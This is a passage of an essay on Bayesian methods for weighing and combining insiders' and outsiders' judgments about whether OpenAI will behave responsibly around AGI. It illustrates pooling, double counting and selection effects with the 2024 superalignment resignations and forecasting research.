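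The next table applies this to the earlier example and adds a third outsider, who also starts at 60% but considers the missed pledge weaker evidence. This person thinks an irresponsible company is only one and a half times as likely as a responsible one to miss such a pledge, perhaps because they believe that well-meaning companies often miss them too. Their estimate falls to 50%.

| Outsider compared with the insider | Gap before publication | Gap after publication | Source of the remaining gap |
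|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 1/6 | 1 | None |
| Pessimistic | 1.4 | 8.5 | Priors |
| Hopeful, with a milder reading | 1/6 | 1/4 | Reading of the evidence |

The gap between the hopeful and the pessimistic outsider has to be measured in odds, because percentage points can mislead. The hopeful outsider's odds are 8.5 times the pessimist's both before and after publication, so publication has settled none of their disagreement, even though the gap in percentage points fell from 45 to 17.

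*Why do Forecasters Disagree?* (Patton and Timmermann, 2010) applied similar reasoning to professional forecasters' monthly predictions of American growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008, with about 26 forecasters taking part at a time. They disagreed most when the outcome was two years away, although private information should matter most shortly before the outcome, because today's news is a poor guide to the economy in two years. The same forecasters also tended to predict higher or lower than the others from one year to the next. In forecasts of growth up to a year ahead, someone in the most optimistic third had a 63% chance of being there again the following year, compared with 33% if positions were random. Patton and Timmermann concluded that the forecasters differed mainly in their priors or their models of the economy.

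Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, also tried to measure the sources of disagreement separately. They attributed nearly all the disagreement in forecasts made two years ahead to initial beliefs, but only 30% in the shortest-range forecasts. They attributed the rest to how much weight forecasters gave their priors and how they interpreted public information.

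OpenAI's conduct around AGI is also a distant outcome, which suggests that starting beliefs should matter a lot there too. But the comparison with economic forecasts is imperfect, partly because economic growth tends to return to its average, so old news about it soon loses its value. A company may keep the same leaders for many years, and a broken promise can remain informative for as long as they stay. Economic forecasters also find out every year who was right, which people predicting conduct around AGI can't do.

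### When the gap doesn't close

A gap may remain after publication because some of the evidence is still private. Suppose the insider's likelihood ratio of 1/6 came from two facts, with ratios of 1/2 and 1/3, and only the weaker one, with the ratio of 1/2, becomes public. The hopeful outsider then falls from 60% to 43%, still well above the insider's 20%. An observer might attribute the remaining gap to different priors, but it would disappear if the other fact also became public.

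This is a serious problem for any test that uses May 2024. For example, insiders who had heard Murati's alleged remark that the promise on computing power was never realistic still had private evidence until April 2026.

People may also disagree about how far to trust whoever publishes the fact. Suppose a newspaper runs one story a week about a company. If the paper is fair, a story has a 10% chance of being critical when the company is responsible and a 90% chance when it isn't. If the paper is hostile, the chance is 90% either way. A reader who is 60% confident that the company is responsible, and sure that the paper is fair, falls to 14% after one critical story and below 2% after two. A reader with the same starting belief who thinks the paper is equally likely to be fair or hostile falls to 45% and then 43%. Further critical stories will barely lower that reader's confidence, because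 a hostile paper is as likely to criticize a responsible company as an irresponsible one.

Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, found that people who disagree about a source's bias can keep disagreeing however much public information they receive, and that longer exposure can push their opinions further apart. Standard results imply that beliefs eventually merge if everyone knows how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis. But Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning*, proved that even a tiny uncertainty about those probabilities can leave people permanently far apart.

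In practice, investors seem to interpret the same news differently. Kandel and Pearson (1995), in *Differential Interpretation of Public Signals and Trade in Speculative Markets*, studied share trading around public announcements and how brokerage analysts revised their profit forecasts. Neither pattern fitted the assumption that everyone interprets an announcement identically.

Some LessWrong users had the same kind of doubt about the reporting on OpenAI. In the discussion of the resignations, several questioned the competence of the New York Times reporter who had covered them, and one advised others not to trust him. Another was also wary of him but thought the article was probably true.

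### Applying the test to May 2024

Because hardly anyone recorded their probabilities, the written reactions allow only a rough version of the test.

The clearest movement came from outsiders who had been hopeful or unsure, such as the trusting forum user and the LessWrong reader who had only suspected that the safety team was powerless. Both moved towards the view that Kokotajlo and Leike already held. This fits the explanation that they had disagreed with the insiders because they lacked evidence, although the forum user also had other reasons for changing their view.

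The commenter who had already written off OpenAI said that the resignations didn't raise their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Someone who already thinks a safety team can't change anything has little reason to expect more danger when it leaves, so the commenter wasn't necessarily making the pessimist's mistake of ignoring news because they expected it. We can't tell from the comment whether their opinion of OpenAI itself fell.

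Private evidence wasn't the only thing dividing people, since a hopeful outsider could have weighed the commenter's public reasons differently. The commenter counted even the design of the superalignment project as a bad sign, because they would expect that approach from a company that wanted only to look safe. Others took the same project as a sign of good faith.

Part of that disagreement disappeared once people explained their views. When another user described OpenAI as a set of rival factions, the commenter replied that this was "basically my model as well". The two discovered this in a handful of messages, but most of OpenAI's former staff couldn't safely have talked so openly.

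Other disagreements persisted after the evidence was published. Yann LeCun and Leike, for example, disagreed because they had different priors about AI rather than about OpenAI, so no revelation about computing power could have persuaded LeCun of Leike's view. Joshua Achiam and Kokotajlo also still disagreed sharply in June 2024, when both had inside knowledge of the company and could read every published report. They probably had different priors or interpreted the evidence differently, though each may have known things the other didn't.

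Private evidence therefore explains much of why hopeful outsiders lost confidence more slowly than the critics inside OpenAI. It explains much less of the disagreement among people who had followed the company closely, whether or not they worked there. We can't calculate from these reactions what percentage of the differences came from evidence rather than starting beliefs.

Asking both groups three questions on 1 May 2024 would have been a far better way to separate differences in evidence from differences in starting beliefs. How likely is OpenAI to behave responsibly around AGI? How likely is it that the company gave the superalignment team the computing power it promised? What would your first answer be if you learned that it hadn't? A hopeful outsider would have answered the first and third questions with 60% and 20%, and a pessimist with 15% and 3%. Someone equally hopeful who saw the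 broken promise as weaker evidence would have answered 60% and 50%. The insiders would have stood out on the second question because they already knew whether the team had received the computing power.

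## How should insiders' and outsiders' views be combined?

Anyone combining insiders' and outsiders' views should count each piece of evidence once, however many people report it. This is difficult with news from inside a company because it often arrives twice, for example when a researcher resigns over a problem and a newspaper describes the same problem months later.

### Counting the same evidence twice

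Suppose an outsider gives a company a 60% chance of behaving responsibly around the time of AGI. A researcher resigns, and the outsider is certain she did so because she saw something six times as likely at an irresponsible company as at a responsible one. The outsider therefore divides the odds of responsible behavior by six, which lowers the probability to 20%. A newspaper then reports what she saw. The outsider should stay at 20%, because the report only confirms what they had already assumed. Dividing by six again would count the same evidence twice and lower the probability to 4%.

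Outsiders can rarely be that certain, because people resign for many reasons. Suppose the problem was a skipped safety review, and that an irresponsible company has a 60% chance of skipping it and a responsible one 10%. The researcher resigns 70% of the time if her company skipped the review and 20% of the time, for other reasons, if it didn't. Her chance of resigning is then 50% at an irresponsible company (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 25% at a responsible one (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). Her resignation therefore halves the outsider's odds that the company is responsible, lowering the probability from 60% to 43%.

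If the newspaper then confirms that the company skipped the review, the outsider should move to 20%, the same figure they would reach from the newspaper report alone. The researcher's resignation mattered only because it suggested that something like this had happened, which the outsider now knows. Dividing the odds at 43% by six would give 11%, but that would count part of the evidence twice. If the newspaper instead finds that the company held the review, the outsider should rise to 77%, above where they started.

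The easiest way to avoid the mistake is to start from the estimate made before the resignation and update it using the published fact. The resignation is further evidence only if the researcher probably had other, unpublished reasons for distrust.

Kokotajlo's case shows why an insider's reasons for leaving matter. He had lost confidence in OpenAI partly because he heard about the India test, so a reader who already thought less of the company because he left should not have counted the test in full as further evidence. Staff usually saw the exit agreement only when they left, so it probably had little to do with his decision to resign, and the reader could count nearly all of Vox's report on the agreements as new evidence.

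People double-count even when someone explains the overlap to them. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an independent estimate, and one group of participants saw all four. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and its average with each of the other three. When the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, for example, this group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could still work out the original estimates, which average 7.75. Someone who simply averaged the four numbers shown got 9.88, because the first computer's 12 had gone into all of them.

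Most participants either corrected for the overlap fully or ignored it almost completely. The mistake of ignoring it nearly disappeared when they had only two messages, and the vast majority avoided it after seeing both versions of the task. Enke and Zimmermann concluded that people could do the arithmetic but often failed to notice that they needed to. Newspaper readers have a harder task than these participants, who knew exactly which computer had supplied each number.

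### Why averaging fails

Averaging insiders' and outsiders' estimates treats them all as equally well informed. Suppose an insider and an outsider both started at 60%. The insider has since seen private evidence and moved to 20%, while the outsider has seen nothing new. Their average is 40%, but the combined estimate should be 20%, because the insider has already taken the 60% starting point into account. Adding more uninformed outsiders makes the average worse. With nine of them and one insider, it is 56%.

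Averaging also fails when everyone is well informed. Suppose two insiders started at 60% and have reached 20% and 33% on unrelated evidence. Each has a reason for distrust that the other lacks, so someone who knew both reasons would be more worried than either of them. The rule is to start from the shared prior and multiply by each independent likelihood ratio:

combined odds = prior odds × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

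An insider's likelihood ratio is their current odds divided by their prior odds. The first insider moved from 3:2 to 1:4, a ratio of 1/6, and the second from 3:2 to 1:2, a ratio of 1/3. Multiplying the shared prior odds of 3:2 by both ratios gives odds of 1:12, or a probability of about 8%, which is lower than any average of the insiders' own probabilities of 20% and 33%.

| People combined, all starting from 60% | Simple average | Correct answer |
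|---|---|---|
| An insider at 20% and an uninformed outsider at 60% | 40% | 20% |
| An insider at 20% and nine uninformed outsiders at 60% | 56% | 20% |
| Insiders at 20% and 33% with unrelated evidence | 27% | 8% |
| The same insiders, if the second saw only some of what the first saw | 27% | 20% |
| The same insiders, if they saw identical events and interpreted them differently | 27% | Between 20% and 33% |

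In the fourth row, the second insider adds nothing because the first already knew all the evidence behind the 33%. An average is reasonable only in the last row, because there the two insiders give different opinions of the same evidence.

In practice, two insiders' evidence usually overlaps only in part. As a rough rule, if about half of the second insider's evidence is new, an outsider can use the square root of that insider's ratio. The square root of 1/3 is 0.58, which gives a combined estimate of 13%.

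A reader can apply the formula by taking the prior from an outsider and the likelihood ratios from an insider. An outsider who has studied how dozens of companies kept or broke their promises may have a better prior than an employee who has worked at only one or two, but the employee has better evidence about this company. Combining their views this way uses more of what both know than averaging their conclusions.

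### When is evidence independent?

Two insiders who have never met can still have overlapping evidence. The formula requires their observations to be unrelated once we know whether the company is responsible, but they are often related when the same person or habit caused several incidents.

Suppose a responsible company has a 20% chance of having a chief executive who is careless about promises, and an irresponsible company has an 80% chance. A careless chief executive breaks any given promise 90% of the time, and a careful one 10% of the time. An outsider who thinks a company is 60% likely to be responsible should lower that to 35% after an insider reports a broken promise. If a second insider from another department reports a different broken promise, the outsider should lower it to 28%, not the 16% that would follow from treating the reports as independent. The second report is less informative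 because the first had already made it likely that the chief executive was careless.

Further broken promises could never lower this outsider's estimate below 27%. Enough of them would make the outsider certain that the chief executive was careless, but a responsible company might still have a careless chief executive, perhaps with a strong board to restrain him. Many complaints about OpenAI concern Altman's candour, so their effect is limited in a similar way. An outsider would learn more from evidence about something else, such as how the safety panel worked, than from another story about Altman contradicting himself.

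### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities into one. A linear pool averages the probabilities, giving some people more weight if desired. A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds. For two people with equal weight, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root.

For two insiders who estimate 20% and 33%, the linear pool gives 27% and the logarithmic pool 26%. The pools differ more when somebody is nearly certain. If one person says 1% and another 50%, the linear pool gives 26% and the logarithmic pool 9%. Both pools always give a result between the lowest and highest estimates, so neither can give the 8% that the two insiders' unrelated evidence supports.

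Forecasters often correct for this by extremizing, which means moving the average further from the middle. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) shows why with the coin of unknown bias that Aumann also used. Suppose two experts each see a different toss, and both see heads. Their estimates of the chance of heads on the next toss average 2/3, but the two heads together support 3/4. Each expert's estimate reflects only part of the evidence, so if several experts have moved in the same direction, the combined evidence should usually move the estimate further than their average.

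Extremizing should move the pooled estimate away from the prior, which isn't always 50%. Suppose two insiders both started at 60% and each fell to 55% on independent evidence. Their combined evidence supports about 50%. Someone who extremizes away from 50%, by squaring the pooled odds, gets about 60%, which is where the insiders started, so the bad news has no effect. Outsiders can make this mistake when they know insiders' current estimates but not their starting ones.

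### Methods for shared information

How far to extremize depends on how much evidence people share, which their estimates alone can't show. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with two coins, one fair and one with heads on both sides. Somebody picks a coin at random, and two observers each see it land heads once. Each gives a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The combined estimate should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but rise to 4/5 if they saw different tosses.

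One model for combining forecasts treats each forecaster as seeing part of a common pool of information. Averaging works well when everyone sees the same part, but when the parts don't overlap, the combined forecast should be much more extreme than the average. In the version that was tested, everyone has the same amount of information, every pair of forecasters shares the same proportion of it, and the prior is 50%. The model also assumes that forecasters are calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

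Satopää and colleagues tested this version on 44 successful forecasters from a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The forecasters gave probabilities for 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. The simple average scored 0.132, the logarithmic pool 0.128 and their method 0.123. Forecasting the overall frequency of the events every time would have scored 0.152.

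The improvement is modest, and the method would suit AI companies badly because insiders and outsiders don't have the same amount of information. The model also estimates overlap partly from how similar the forecasts are, so it could treat two insiders who independently reached 20% as if they were repeating the same story. Its general lesson is still useful. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends little extremizing when forecasters collaborate closely and much more when their sources differ widely. Members of the superalignment team who distrusted OpenAI fit the first case. Amodei, who left in 2020, and an engineer who joined two years later would be closer to the second.

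Another method, which Palley and Soll call pivoting in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, uses a second question to get information about overlap. Each person gives their own estimate and predicts the average of everyone else's. People with private evidence know that others lack it, so they predict an average closer to the common view than their own estimate, while those without it expect others to agree with them. The gap between the actual and predicted averages therefore shows which way the private evidence points.

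The basic version moves the average by the size of this gap. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends moving it twice as far:

basic pivot = average estimate + (average estimate − average prediction)

neutral pivot = average estimate + 2 × (average estimate − average prediction)

If the insider estimates 20% and nine outsiders estimate 60%, the average is 56%, and all ten people expect the others to average 60%. The basic pivot gives 52% and the neutral pivot 48%. Both move in the right direction but stop far short of 20%, because only one person in ten was informed. An organiser who knew how few people were informed could make a larger correction, but the two formulas are meant for organisers who don't know this.

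Rilling compared these methods on data from twelve experiments in which people estimated calories, grocery prices, the bias of coins, basketball results and trivia answers. The neutral pivot beat the simple average in all twelve and every other method in eight. For calories, the typical error fell from 419 with the simple average to 399 with the basic pivot and 382 with the neutral pivot. His proof that the neutral pivot improves on the average applies to large crowds in which each informed member has separate private evidence. In one coin experiment, the informed people had all seen the same extra tosses, much as members of one safety team might see the same refused requests. The neutral pivot did no better than the basic pivot in that experiment, though it still beat the average.

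Someone who doesn't know how two sources overlap can sometimes do best by ignoring one. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021) looked for the strategy with the best guaranteed result. If a claim is either true or false and only two actions are possible, that strategy is to follow the single best source. Their example is a treatment that helps patients with Covid and harms those with flu. Doctors know how often each disease causes a cough and how often it causes a fever, but not how often the symptoms occur together. Relying on the cough alone guarantees an average benefit of 8.5 points, and relying on the fever alone guarantees 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

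Under this rule, a researcher deciding whether to accept a job at an AI company would rely on the best-informed former employee and ignore the rest. The rule is very cautious because it assumes the worst possible overlap. For someone with several separate decisions to make, de Oliveira and colleagues recommend using the best source for each. A security engineer may be the best source on whether to trust a company with secret data, and a member of the safety team on whether to join that team.

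### Why groups overlook private evidence

Talking is a natural way to combine evidence, but groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. When every student read all the information about the candidates, 83% of the groups chose the best one.

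Other groups had the same information split among their four members. Each member saw all four of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. Each also saw a more favorable selection of facts about at least one rival. The members could have recovered the complete information by each mentioning two facts, and the instructions warned them that their information might differ. Only 18% of these 38 groups chose the best candidate.

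Discussion slightly reduced support for the best candidate in these groups, from 25% to 20% of members in one version of the experiment and from 21% to 17% in the other. Afterwards, members remembered more good points about the winner, mostly points that everyone had known from the start. All seven groups that chose the best candidate had begun with at least two members who favoured that person.

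In a later experiment with groups of three, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that members again spent more time on facts they all knew. But the quality of their decision depended only on how many facts they discussed that just one member had known.

These students had little at stake and were free to say anything. Former OpenAI staff had contracts and friendships to worry about, so their private evidence was probably even less likely to enter public discussion. Information was also divided among members of OpenAI's old board, since McCauley, Toner and Sutskever had each learned of different episodes.

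### Asking insiders the right questions

An outsider who wants to learn from an insider should ask for evidence as well as a conclusion. Some useful questions are:

- What did you see yourself, and what did you hear from others?
- When did you learn it, and who else knew?
- How likely did you think responsible behaviour was before that, and how likely do you think it is now?
- What did you see that raised your confidence in the company?

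The third question separates an insider's evidence from their starting beliefs. An insider whose estimate fell from 60% to 20% and another whose estimate fell from 30% to 7% have both divided their odds by about six. An outsider who starts at 60% and fully accepts the second insider's evidence should therefore move to 20%. Moving to 7% would also mean adopting that insider's lower starting estimate, which didn't come from the evidence.

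Confidentiality agreements may prevent a full answer to the first question. A former employee who can't describe an incident might still be able to say that they know of two serious ones, that they witnessed both, and that the press has reported neither. This is much more useful to outsiders than "I lost confidence". If a story broke later and the employee could say that it covered one of the two incidents, outsiders would also know that the other was still unreported.

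It is best to record people's estimates before they read what others think. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang studied a website where people forecast company profits. The more public information users looked at first, the less weight they gave to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the group's combined forecast became less accurate because it included less of their private information. Similarly, an employee who reads a dozen articles about OpenAI before giving an opinion may give a sensible one that adds little to the articles.

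### Pool views on conduct, not catastrophe

When insiders' and outsiders' views are pooled, each person should estimate how a company will behave, not the total risk from AI. Suppose two insiders both give their company a 20% chance of behaving responsibly. The first thinks AI carries a 5% risk of catastrophe if the company behaves responsibly and 10% if it doesn't, so her total is 9%. The second puts these risks at 50% and 90%, so his total is 82%. Averaging the totals gives 46%, which hides that they agree about the company.

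The totals are also a poor guide to how much each insider has learned. If both had earlier given the company a 60% chance, the first insider's estimate of catastrophe would have risen from 7% to 9% and the second's from 66% to 82%, even though the evidence about the company was equally strong in both cases. Kokotajlo's 70% estimate of catastrophic harm likewise combines his view of OpenAI with his views on how hard AI is to control, how fast it will develop and how other companies will behave. He had no special access to the facts on most of those questions.

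### Group witnesses by what they saw

Before counting witnesses, an outsider should work out which of them are describing the same events. The table does this for some of the main allegations about OpenAI.

| Allegation | Where it comes from | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| The India test skipped its safety review | Kokotajlo, Hagey's reporting and the New Yorker | One event. Kokotajlo heard about it from others, possibly including the reporters' sources |
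| The superalignment team got too little computing power | Leike, Fortune's half a dozen sources and the New Yorker's four | One shortfall at one team, and some of the unnamed sources may be the same people |
| Altman misreported a lawyer's opinion about the safety panel | Sutskever's memos and Murati's testimony | Probably one source, since the story concerns what Altman told Murati |
| Altman denied that a term in the Microsoft contract existed | Amodei's notes | A separate event four years earlier, but also about Altman's candour |
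| OpenAI threatened to cancel vested equity | The documents Vox published | Little overlap with the others, and no need to rely on a witness |

More witnesses to one event make it more certain that the event happened, but they don't make the event worse. In the earlier example, the researcher's resignation brought the outsider's estimate to 43%. If ten colleagues confirm that the company skipped the same review, the estimate can fall close to 20%, but no lower. An eleventh person who reports a different problem could move it further than all ten did.

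### Correct for who speaks

Worried employees are more likely to leave and speak out, and this also affects which facts become public. Critics look for broken promises and have less reason to mention the ones a company kept.

Suppose a responsible company breaks 2% of its promises and an irresponsible one breaks 10%, and an outsider thinks a particular company is 60% likely to be responsible. If the outsider picks one of its promises at random and finds that the company broke it, the likelihood ratio is 1/5 and the outsider's estimate falls to 23%. If instead a critic searches through fifty promises and reports one that the company broke, the estimate should fall only to 49%, because the critic had a 64% chance of finding at least one broken promise at a responsible company and more than a 99% chance at an irresponsible one.

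OpenAI's pledge on computing power is closer to the first case. It was the company's most prominent promise to its safety researchers, and people could have named it as a test in July 2023, before anyone knew whether OpenAI would keep it. The small contradictions in Sutskever's memos are closer to the second case, because he chose them to make an argument. Outsiders can reduce this problem by listing in advance the promises they intend to check. They can also talk to people who stayed, and ask critics what the company did well.

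### Can outsiders check an insider's likelihood ratio?

One objection is that all this depends on likelihood ratios that outsiders can't verify. An insider may say that a fact is six times as likely at an irresponsible company as at a responsible one, but outsiders can't see the fact and have no experience of running an AI company.

If the insider can describe the fact, outsiders can estimate their own ratio by asking how often a responsible company would do the same thing, and they can give a range if they are unsure. Someone who starts at 60% and can't decide whether a skipped review should divide the odds by two or by six would end up between 43% and 20%. That range is wide, but all of it is below 60%. A reader who doesn't update is in effect claiming that the ratio is exactly 1.

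When the insider can't describe the fact, the objection is much stronger. Outsiders then have to judge whether to trust the insider, and one way is to check the insider's earlier claims. For example, Microsoft eventually confirmed the India test, which is a reason to give more weight to Kokotajlo's other factual claims about OpenAI, but a much weaker reason to accept his forecasts about AI.

### Does deference reward claims nobody can check?

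The other objection is that if outsiders defer to anyone who claims to have seen something alarming, people with a grudge, a rival company or a book to sell will make the same claim. Expensive choices, such as Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit agreement, help show that a critic is sincere, but few critics have made such choices.

Outsiders who do this arithmetic already have some protection against unfounded complaints. In the example of the skipped review, a researcher who had seen nothing wrong still resigned 20% of the time. Suppose public complaints replace resignations, and a researcher who has seen nothing wrong complains 50% of the time because complaining brings attention. The chance of a complaint is then 62% at an irresponsible company and 52% at a responsible one, so a complaint should lower an outsider's confidence that the company is responsible only from 60% to 56%. As unfounded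 complaints become more common, each complaint deserves less weight. The drawback is that honest insiders with real evidence also lose influence.

Economists have tried to solve this by paying people in ways that reward honest answers. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such methods for questions whose answers nobody can check. He concluded that he couldn't yet recommend them, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak, and most are too complicated for respondents to understand.

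Some of the simpler methods would be particularly bad for learning from insiders. One pays people when their answers match. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph will label it "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species. An employee who alone knew about a skipped safety review would leave it out for the same reason. In another method, participants earn more for correctly predicting skilled forecasters' answers. This made forecasts significantly more accurate in a trial with 1,284 people, but it would discourage an insider from reporting a fact the forecasters didn't know.

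These methods also assume that people care only about the payment. A former employee who now works for a competitor, or who wants the government to regulate the industry, cares about what readers do with the answer.

Rewards for accuracy work much better when somebody might check the answers. Lehmann points out that a suitable scoring rule still encourages honesty when a check is only possible, not certain, at least for people who don't mind financial risk. This is another reason to ask about lab conduct instead of catastrophe, since nobody expects to be paid after a catastrophe. In early 2024 an insider could have given an independent organisation a sealed estimate of the superalignment team's share of computing power. The organisation could then have compared it with figures that newspapers later published, though OpenAI disputes them. The insider's confidentiality agreement might have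 forbidden even this, and a court or regulator would be better placed to demand the answer.

Until someone can check an insider's claim, outsiders can give it partial weight and record why. If documents later confirm the claim, outsiders can give it full weight, as the one in the first example did in moving from 43% to 20%. If documents contradict it, outsiders can remove that weight and trust the insider less next time. Companies' claims deserve the same treatment, including OpenAI's summary of the review that cleared Altman.
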